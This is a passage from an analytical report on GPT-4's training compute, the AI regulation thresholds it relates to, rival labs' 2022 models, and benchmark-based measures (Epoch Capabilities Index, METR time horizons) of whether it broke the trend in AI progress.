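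Two days later, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of "frontier AI", which they defined mainly as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. At the time this meant GPT-4 and anything better, although the declaration did not name a model or set a compute threshold. Several governments and companies also made a legally non-binding agreement that governments should help test new models before release.

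### The EU agreement in December

GPT-4 influenced the EU's AI Act less than the timing suggests. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before OpenAI had trained either model. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, the member states agreed on a draft that already covered general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added stricter duties for such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect European developers. The negotiators reached an agreement on 8 December 2023.

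ChatGPT made general-purpose models much more prominent in the negotiations, and GPT-4 most clearly influenced where the EU drew the line between ordinary models and those posing "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces that provision, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

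The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. When the Commission first described the deal in December 2023, it said that GPT-4 was above the threshold and that Google's Gemini probably was too.

A company can calculate training compute before a run starts, an advantage the pause letter's wording lacked. In the Act's introductory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, lawmakers call compute "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's ability. The total includes pre-training, post-training and the creation of artificial training data. Lawmakers also expect the threshold to change as methods improve.

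### GPT-4 against the two thresholds

The table compares the two thresholds with Epoch AI's range for GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 figure assumes that OpenAI increased compute in two equal steps between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Model and estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold (10²⁵) | Multiple of the US threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4, low end | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.82 | 0.082 |
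| GPT-4, central | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, high end | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 | 0.44 |

On the central estimates, the original ChatGPT, which most people were reacting to, would have been well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was probably above it. If the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold is about nine in ten.

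The US threshold was nearly five times the central estimate of GPT-4's compute and more than twice the high estimate. A successor with ten times GPT-4's compute, half a generation by OpenAI's earlier practice, would have exceeded both thresholds. The difference between the two thresholds therefore mattered mainly for models the size of GPT-4 or slightly larger.

### What became of the rules

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal reporting requirement that applied at 10²⁶ operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes separate agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave a US standards agency access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every leading developer or require the results to be made public.

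The EU rules survived, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The threshold is still 10²⁵, though the law requires the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with technology. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as the text stood in July 2026, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

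The United States returned to early access in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order contains no compute threshold. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

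The scheme is officially voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short.

Events later that month made it look less voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the think tank Center for American Progress, reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

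Adam Conner concluded in the article that the administration had created a licensing system in practice. OpenAI's own account partly supports him, because the government did influence when the public got a model. But a request to one company and export controls on another do not establish what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Conner (2026) returned to the subject on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, written for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had still not published its framework, and he noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could also share them with foreign governments.

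### Which rules would have revealed GPT-4 in time

None of these rules existed during the lag before GPT-4's release, from August 2022 to March 2023. If they had, some would have given governments much more warning than others.

| Rule | Would it have covered GPT-4? | When would the government have known? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes, as a model stronger than any released | No fixed time |
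| US order, October 2023 | No, GPT-4 was too small | Before training, if the threshold had been lower |
| EU AI Act | Probably | During training or earlier |
| US order, June 2026 | Probably not | At most about a month before release to partners |

The EU rule would have worked best. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. According to notes published by Mishcon de Reya, developers can know this before training ends because they reserve computing power in advance.

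At the speed assumed earlier, 25,000 chips would have reached 10²⁵ operations after about 37 days of a 78-day run. OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission by day 51, almost four weeks before training finished. European officials would have known about GPT-4 by the summer of 2022, before Bill Gates saw it and months before ChatGPT's launch. This assumes that OpenAI already planned to sell the model in Europe and that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold. The officials would have learned how much compute the model used, but not what it could do.

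Biden's order required more useful information, and required it earlier, because it covered planned training and safety test results. But GPT-4 would have been too small to fall under it. The rule on computing clusters would not have applied either, because it started at 10²⁰ operations a second, and 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips can perform at most about 7.8 × 10¹⁸. With a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same order would probably have given the US government notice of the run before it began and the safety test results later.

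The July 2023 commitments would have covered GPT-4 if officials had written them a year earlier, with GPT-3.5 as the baseline. OpenAI would have promised to do the testing it did anyway and to share information about risks, but it would have had no deadline for telling a government that the model existed.

GPT-4 would probably not have qualified under the 2026 order, since testers found it poor at writing software attacks. If it had, the date by which the government needed access would depend on who counts as a trusted partner. Thirty days before the public release was 12 February 2023, when Bing's users already had the model. Thirty days before Bing's launch was 8 January, about four months after OpenAI finished training. The government would have needed access by the summer of 2022 only if the outside testers counted as partners.

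## What rivals had and how long they took to match GPT-4, 2022 to early 2024

Like OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Anthropic trained language models in 2022 that the public could not use. The evidence suggests that several companies had privately reached roughly GPT-3.5's level, but that none had matched GPT-4. If one had, the leap of March 2023 would have been partly an illusion, because people were comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT, the best model they had been able to try.

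### Models that stayed in-house in 2022

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented its model Chinchilla in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Earlier research had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text.

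DeepMind tested this rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the company's earlier model Gopher. It was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher with about the same compute, roughly 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher and 2.5 points less than OpenAI later reported for GPT-3.5. On Epoch AI's central estimate, GPT-4 used about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

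DeepMind intended Chinchilla for its own researchers. "We will not make this model available publicly," Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in the model's documentation, adding that nobody should build applications on it without further work on safety and fairness.

Google followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. That works out at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as the 2.6 × 10²⁴ inferred earlier for GPT-3.5. In October, Google presented Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. It scored 75.2 per cent on MMLU, five points above GPT-3.5 and 11 below GPT-4. OpenAI listed no higher score by a rival when it released GPT-4.

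Google also adapted PaLM for mathematics and called the result Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued PaLM's training on scientific papers and web pages containing formulas, which added only about 3 per cent to PaLM's training compute. They also tried majority voting, where the model solves each problem dozens of times and gives its most common answer. As with CodeT, this works because correct solutions agree with one another.

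| Model | MATH (contest problems) | GSM-8K (school problems) | Science and mathematics part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Minerva, one answer | 33.6% | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Minerva, majority vote | 50.3% | 78.5% | 75.0% |

OpenAI's best publicly available model at the time, almost certainly text-davinci-002 from the GPT-3.5 family, scored 19.1 per cent on MATH in the same study. In June 2022, Google therefore had a model that was much better at mathematics than anything the public could use. *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022) announced the model with a website where people could browse its answers to sample problems but not submit their own problems.

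Google's reasons for holding these models back are less clear than DeepMind's. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave none in their main text, though they noted that Minerva still performed well below human level and that they had no automatic way to check its reasoning. Cost may also have mattered, since a model of PaLM's size needs nearly eight times as much computation per word as Chinchilla and would be expensive to offer to millions of people.

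Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, held back its first model for a different reason. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* reports that the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that Anthropic had not released the model because it was "worried that it would kick off an arms race", NDTV reported. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

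Amodei was speaking more than three years later, and the story reflects well on his company, but Anthropic had said something similar at the time. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published six days before the launch, explained that the company had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This suggests that the first Claude was ahead of the models the public could use in 2022, though Anthropic published no scores from that year to show by how much.

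### How close the hidden models came

OpenAI's table of GPT-4 results also lists the best score by another company's language model on each of seven benchmarks. These models were given a few worked examples at most and had no special training for the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best rival | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.7 (U-PaLM) | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 84.2 (LLaMA) | 85.5 | 95.3 |
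| ARC (school science) | 85.2 (PaLM) | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 85.1 (PaLM) | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.2 (PaLM) | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.8 (PaLM) | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| GSM-8K | 58.8 (Minerva) | 57.1 | 92.0 |

U-PaLM is PaLM with a little extra training, and LLaMA is a model that Meta shared with researchers in February 2023. The rivals beat GPT-3.5 on four benchmarks, tied on one and lost on two, though only the programming loss was large. GPT-4 beat them on all seven. The comparison slightly favors the rivals because it uses whichever of their models scored best on each benchmark.

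Specialised systems came closer to GPT-4. OpenAI also listed a version of Chinchilla that had extra training on school mathematics and a second model to choose among its answers. It scored 87.3 per cent on GSM-8K, less than five points below GPT-4, which had trained on some of that benchmark's practice problems. On DROP, a system built for the task beat GPT-4 by 88.4 to 80.9. Anyone who had followed the research would therefore have seen GPT-4's gain in school mathematics as less of a leap, but none of these systems came close to GPT-4 across the full range of tests.

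ChatGPT would have seemed much less sudden if the public had been able to use PaLM and the first Claude in 2022. GPT-4 would still have been clearly better than any other model.

### Catching up

Google launched PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023 and Anthropic launched Claude 2 on 11 July. Each company reported that its model scored between 78 and 79 per cent on MMLU, about halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

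Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023 and opened it to paying subscribers on 8 February 2024. Google was the first to make a serious claim to have beaten GPT-4, but the result depended on how the models were tested. Google reported 90.0 per cent on MMLU for Gemini Ultra and 87.3 for GPT-4 when each model could draw on 32 attempts at a question. On the usual test, with five examples and one answer, GPT-4 led by 86.4 to 83.7. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then scored 86.8 on that test, slightly more than GPT-4.

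The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern. The scores below come from the December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's data, which does not include PaLM 2 or Gemini Ultra.

| Model | Date in the data | ECI | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| Chinchilla | 29 March 2022 | 111.0 | 89.9–116.4 |
| PaLM | 4 April 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9–118.8 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
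| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 119.2 | 106.1–125.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 |

Claude 2 came out four months after GPT-4 but scored about the same as GPT-3.5. If the first Claude was no better than Claude 2, it did not match GPT-4 either.

The error ranges are too wide to prove from the index alone that GPT-4 was better than Claude 2, or that Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4. Some scores are also odd. Claude Instant, which Anthropic sold as a smaller and cheaper model, has 121.5, more than Claude 2. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 has 121.9, about four points less than the original. If 121.9 were the right score for both versions, GPT-4 would have been less than three points ahead of Claude 2.

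*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the index, ranked the models in the same order, with 1.40 for Claude 2, 1.60 for GPT-4 and 1.67 for Claude 3 Opus on a different scale. Its data overlap with the index's, so this is only a weak check. METR's time horizons, which come from separate tests, also put Claude 3 Opus barely ahead of GPT-4, at 6.4 minutes against 5.4. Claude 3 Opus is best described as the first clear equal of GPT-4.

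### A year at the top

In July 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long each model had held the highest score on its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. That count ends on 29 February 2024, the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name, though Anthropic announced the model on 4 March. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models had taken the lead since GPT-4, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* highlighted their short leads, which had a median of about seven weeks.

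Epoch AI counts any higher score, however small the margin, as a change of leader. If a new model had to win by a statistically significant margin, some of the short leads would last longer, and so would GPT-4's, since Claude 3 Opus won by less than a point.

GPT-4's lead would be shorter if Gemini Ultra had an index score above GPT-4's. It would have ended after 267 days, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, or after 331 days, when subscribers got access. Even 267 days is more than two and a half times as long as o1's lead.

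Over those 352 days, the best score on the index rose by only 0.8 points. The frontier may have advanced more than this, because the December 2025 data have no score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, while its rivals were still trying to match GPT-4. A later version, from April 2024, scores 127.3, slightly more than Claude 3 Opus. METR estimated a time horizon of 8.6 minutes for the November version and 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4, although the error ranges overlap.

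The Decoder pointed out that the figures could mean either that GPT-4 was an exceptional model or that competition has become much fiercer since. Epoch AI started its comparison with GPT-4 because scores for earlier models are sparse, and it considers it unlikely that any earlier model led for as long. Yet in Epoch AI's December 2025 data, no model released in the year after GPT-3.5 has a higher score. If GPT-3.5 dates from 15 March 2022, it led for 364 days, slightly longer than GPT-4.

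That figure is doubtful because many of the published GPT-3.5 scores come from later models in the family. Counting from the release of text-davinci-003 in November 2022, the lead was only 106 days. Still, the figure is a reason not to treat a year at the top as unique to GPT-4. Long leads may have been normal when few companies were training models of this size and some of them did not release theirs.

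### Did a rival hold back an equal of GPT-4?

A company that had a model as good as GPT-4 in March 2023 would have had strong reasons to release it. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid starting a race, but by then the race had started, and a model no better than GPT-4 would not have advanced the public frontier. Google was under pressure to answer ChatGPT and chose to launch PaLM 2, a weaker model than GPT-4. It is unlikely to have done so if it had a much better model ready to sell. Preparing a large model for customers takes time, and OpenAI had spent seven months preparing GPT-4, so a rival's equivalent might not have appeared until the autumn, but it should not have taken a year.

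The companies' disclosures about training fit this. When Google launched PaLM 2 in May 2023, it said that Gemini was still in training. Anthropic said that Claude 3 Opus had learned from web text up to August 2023, so the model cannot have finished training before roughly that month. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. Anthropic was therefore about a year or more behind, counting from either the end of training or release.

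Some company may have trained a model equal to GPT-4 and never released it in any form, perhaps because it cost too much to run or failed safety tests. No such model from that period is publicly known, although Amodei has spoken openly about the Claude model that Anthropic held back in 2022.

A shortage of chips is a more plausible explanation for the delay. By the estimates above, GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM, and Anthropic was a small company that had to rent its computing power. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus at about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, but this is weak evidence that rivals caught up once they had enough compute for a run of that size. Epoch AI estimated the Claude 3 Opus figure from the model's benchmark scores, and that method gives similar estimates for models with similar scores, whatever compute they used.

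If access to chips held rivals back, OpenAI's lead was real but came partly from money and Microsoft's supercomputers rather than better ideas. Chips explain Google's delay less well, because Google designed its own and had trained PaLM by April 2022. It may have started its next very large training run later than OpenAI did.

### Why a lead is not a break in the trend

A lead is measured against other companies, and a break in the trend against earlier progress. Either can occur without the other.

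Suppose the best score on some index has risen by ten points a year and now stands at 100. A year later, one company releases a model that scores 110, and its nearest rival takes another year to match it. The first company has a year's lead, but its model is exactly on trend. If two companies had instead released models scoring 140 that same day, neither would have had a lead, but both models would have been three years ahead of the trend.

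GPT-4's 352 days at the top therefore depended partly on how many competitors there were, how many chips they had and when they chose to release their models. One more well-funded rival might have halved the lead without making GPT-4 any less of an advance on GPT-3.5.

The lack of progress after GPT-4 is more relevant to the trend, but it has several possible explanations. GPT-4 may have arrived about a year early, so that the best score stayed flat until the old trend caught up. Progress may have slowed for a year. Or companies may have been releasing large models only about once a year, in which case the best score should have been just as flat in the year before GPT-4. Choosing between these explanations requires scores from before March 2023 as well as after.

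## Whether GPT-4 broke the trend, as measured from 2023 to 2026

Forecasts of GPT-4 based on earlier models were mostly too low. Later measurements put it between exactly on trend and about two years ahead, depending on the measure and on which earlier models set the trend.

### What forecasters expected

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, the blogger Stephen McAleese published a forecast of its abilities. He guessed its training compute, used published scaling laws to estimate its loss, and used the scores of earlier models to estimate from that loss how it would score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. His forecast was 79.4 per cent. The best score at the time was 75.2 per cent, from a fine-tuned version of PaLM. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent.

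In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, McAleese called his prediction fairly accurate because it was only 8.1 per cent below GPT-4's actual score. A reader objected that he should have compared the error rates. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6 per cent of the questions wrong, about 50 per cent more than the 13.6 per cent it actually got wrong.

The reader had the better argument. Close to 100 per cent, a model can gain only a few points even if it improves a great deal. GPT-3.5 got 2.3 questions right for each one it got wrong. The forecast implied 3.9 for GPT-4, and the actual figure was 6.4. If each multiplication of these odds by the same factor counts as an equal step, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by twice as much as the forecast implied. (McAleese could not have made this comparison beforehand, because OpenAI first published GPT-3.5's score along with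 GPT-4's.)

The forecast was off partly because outsiders lacked information about GPT-4's training. McAleese guessed 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate, and assumed that OpenAI would make no significant improvements in method. With the right compute figure, the same procedure would have predicted a higher score.

Forecasters had already underestimated progress before anyone outside OpenAI knew about GPT-4. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that any model would reach on several benchmarks over the next four years. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reviewed the first set, which predicted 12.7 per cent on the MATH contest problems and 57.1 per cent on MMLU by June 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent on MATH, and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5 per cent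 on MMLU. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50 per cent on MATH until 2025.

The fact that GPT-4 beat a forecast is weak evidence that it was unusual, because progress in 2022 was generally faster than informed people expected, and the MATH forecast missed by far more than McAleese's did.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A trend in past scores cannot be used to predict an ability that small models lack entirely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. One of its examples is MMLU, on which models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better. If many abilities behave this way, a large enough increase in compute could produce several of them at once.

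Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how tasks are scored. If errors are independent and a model gets credit only when every step is right, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 1 step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 30 steps |
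|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 21% |

A gradual rise in accuracy per step from 80 to 95 per cent lifts full success on the ten-step task from 11 to 60 per cent. On the 30-step task, the model with 80 per cent accuracy almost never succeeds, while the one with 95 per cent accuracy succeeds about a fifth of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden gains became gradual. When they used many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers exactly right. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two marking schemes. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the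 model rated the correct option highest.

Wei answered on his blog that strict marking often measures the result people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) reported that on some tasks, including MMLU, models stayed at chance until their pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother measures. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) found that apparent thresholds faded as models were trained on the type of task being tested, which suggests that some thresholds reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

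The critics showed that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model, but not that usefulness changes gradually. A program that works three times in five is much more useful than one that works one time in nine, even if its individual steps improved only gradually.

The effect is less extreme on real tasks than in the table. If a model were equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, the tasks it completed 80 per cent of the time would be about a third as long as those it completed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study that introduced METR's time horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a figure of about a quarter. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than independent errors would imply,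 probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. A steady gain in reliability should then produce a less sudden gain in completed tasks than the ten-step example suggests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can exaggerate a step or hide it, so it helps to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

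score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model scores 50 per cent. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and is high if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 100 per cent.

In the December 2025 data, GPT-3.5 has a capability of 118.6 and GPT-4 has a capability of 125.8. The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2.

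| Benchmark | Difficulty (D) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 98% | 99% | 2 |
| Medium | 115 | 67% | 90% | 22 |
| Hard | 140 | 1% | 6% | 4 |

The same 7.2-point step looks tiny on the easy and hard benchmarks and large on the medium one. Real benchmarks differ just as widely in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 92 per cent on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1 per cent on a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong American school pupils. Many of the tests OpenAI chose for the launch were of medium difficulty for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the range where differences show most clearly.

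A computer sets the three numbers by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

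The index's main weakness is its assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, since a model can be strong at coding and weak at interpreting images, but they found that one number predicts most scores fairly well. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index, and developers can train for particular tests. Epoch AI notes that the size of a point is arbitrary. Ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but not necessarily the same gain in usefulness.

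### The same step counted from three dates

GPT-4 scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5. In the December 2025 data, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024, so the gain equaled about ten months of progress at that rate. Whether the gain came faster than that depends on the start date used.

| Period | Length | Points a year | Multiple of the normal pace |
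|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's listed date (15 March 2022) to GPT-4's release | 364 days | 7 | 0.9 |
| End of GPT-3.5's training to end of GPT-4's training | About six months | 14 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT's launch to GPT-4's release | 104 days | 25 | 3.0 |

Counted from March 2022, the pace was normal. Counted from ChatGPT's launch, when most people first met GPT-3.5, it was three times normal.

The middle row is the best guide to how fast OpenAI was moving. The date for the end of GPT-3.5's training, "early 2022", is vague, and if the two runs ended five months apart instead of six, the pace was about twice normal. OpenAI then waited about seven months to release GPT-4, compared with at most two and a half for GPT-3.5. The longer wait widened the gap between the releases, which makes the step look more ordinary on a chart of release dates.

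### How much the normal pace depends on GPT-4

The trend of 8.3 points a year is a doubtful baseline for judging GPT-4, because it was calculated partly from GPT-4's own score. Only six models in the December 2025 data held the record before April 2024. Three came out within eight weeks, between early December 2021 and late January 2022, and the others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4 had scored higher, the trend line would have been steeper, and the jump would have looked less unusual against it.

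Fitting a line only to the models from before GPT-4 does not solve the problem. The record rose from 104 to 118.6 points between early December 2021 and mid-March 2022, a rate of more than 50 points a year, which is implausible as a long-term trend. Epoch AI also warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

Another way is to leave out GPT-4 and draw a line between the models on either side of it, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. The best score rose by 8.0 points between them in just under two years, or 4.1 points a year. On that line, the score for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, is 122.7. GPT-4 scored 3.1 points more, which puts it about nine months ahead of the line. The best score was nearly flat in the year after its release, which fits this.

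A later calculation gives a similar answer. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models without special training in long reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The estimate runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so it excludes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. At that rate, the 7.2-point step equals 14 months of progress, and the three multiples in the table become 1.2, 2.4 and 4.2.

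In this edition GPT-4 has 126.2 points and the fitted line passes through 123.0 in March 2023, so GPT-4 was about six months ahead of the line. That is probably a slight underestimate, because GPT-4 is the earliest of the ten models used to fit the line and pulls that end of it upwards. But Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for a new model at that date runs from about 116 to 131, so GPT-4's score was well within the normal scatter.

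The scores themselves are a larger source of uncertainty. In the December 2025 data, the error ranges for the two models overlap, so the step could easily have been half or twice as large, though the overlap does not make it likely that GPT-3.5 was as good as GPT-4. The size of the step also depends on which GPT-3.5 model is used. The September 2026 data contain three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with scores from 113.0 to 118.2. Measured from the weakest, the step to GPT-4 would be 13 points, or about a year and seven months of progress at 8.3 points a year.

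Epoch AI also looked for when the pace of progress changed. The December 2025 analysis found the best fit in April 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release, but the range of plausible dates begins on 17 March 2023, three days after the release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight kinds of curve, also linked the change to the reasoning models of 2024.

This is weaker evidence against a jump at GPT-4 than it seems. The December analysis fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so it could detect a lasting change of pace but not a single step up followed by progress at the old rate. The method is also prone to false positives. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

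### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons show a bigger step. METR gave people and models the same software and research tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects lasting many hours, and recorded how long successful people took. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the model's chance of success is 50 per cent. The slope β determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, but METR measures a task's difficulty in human time instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

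GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds, and GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes, which is nine times as long, or 3.2 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, so the increase equaled about 21 months of progress at that rate. It took 12 months measured from March 2022, about six months measured between the ends of the two models' training, and three and a half months measured from ChatGPT's launch. Progress was therefore 1.8, 3.6 or 6.3 times the trend rate, depending on the starting point.

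By this measure, GPT-4 came early even from the most generous starting date. Several features of the data make the lead less certain:

- METR could no longer run the original GPT-3.5 models. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had advertised as equivalent, and gave it the original release date.
- The error ranges are wide, at 0.2 to 1.0 minutes for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 to 9.7 for GPT-4. The errors tend to go the same way for all models, though, so the ratio is more reliable than either figure.
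- Tasks shorter than a minute come mostly from a different collection from the longer ones, and success rates drop where one collection gives way to the other. GPT-3.5's time horizon is on one side of that boundary and GPT-4's on the other.

The jump is less striking in plain success rates. GPT-3.5 completed 21 per cent of the tasks on average, and GPT-4 completed 36 per cent. That 15-point gain is still three times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, which took nearly two years.

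A later criticism applies directly to GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used the results to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people, rather than assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. In that range, a small improvement in a model produces a large gain in its time horizon.

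GPT-4's time horizon falls inside this range, at 5.4 minutes in METR's original data and 4 minutes in the reanalysis. The rise from 0.6 to 2 minutes accounts for 1.7 of the 3.2 doublings. That rise alone would be worth about 12 months of progress, which matches the time between the two releases. Counting only that rise understates the step, because the range is not completely flat and because METR's normal pace comes partly from models that crossed the same range. Still, much of GPT-4's lead on this measure may come from the time-horizon scale itself.

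The two measures differ on the size of this jump. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-4's 7.2-point gain would match a 2.7-fold increase in time horizon, but the measured increase was ninefold. Either GPT-4 improved more at carrying out tasks than at answering benchmark questions, or METR's scale exaggerates the difference. The reanalysis suggests that the scale explains at least part of the discrepancy.

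### Far below ten years

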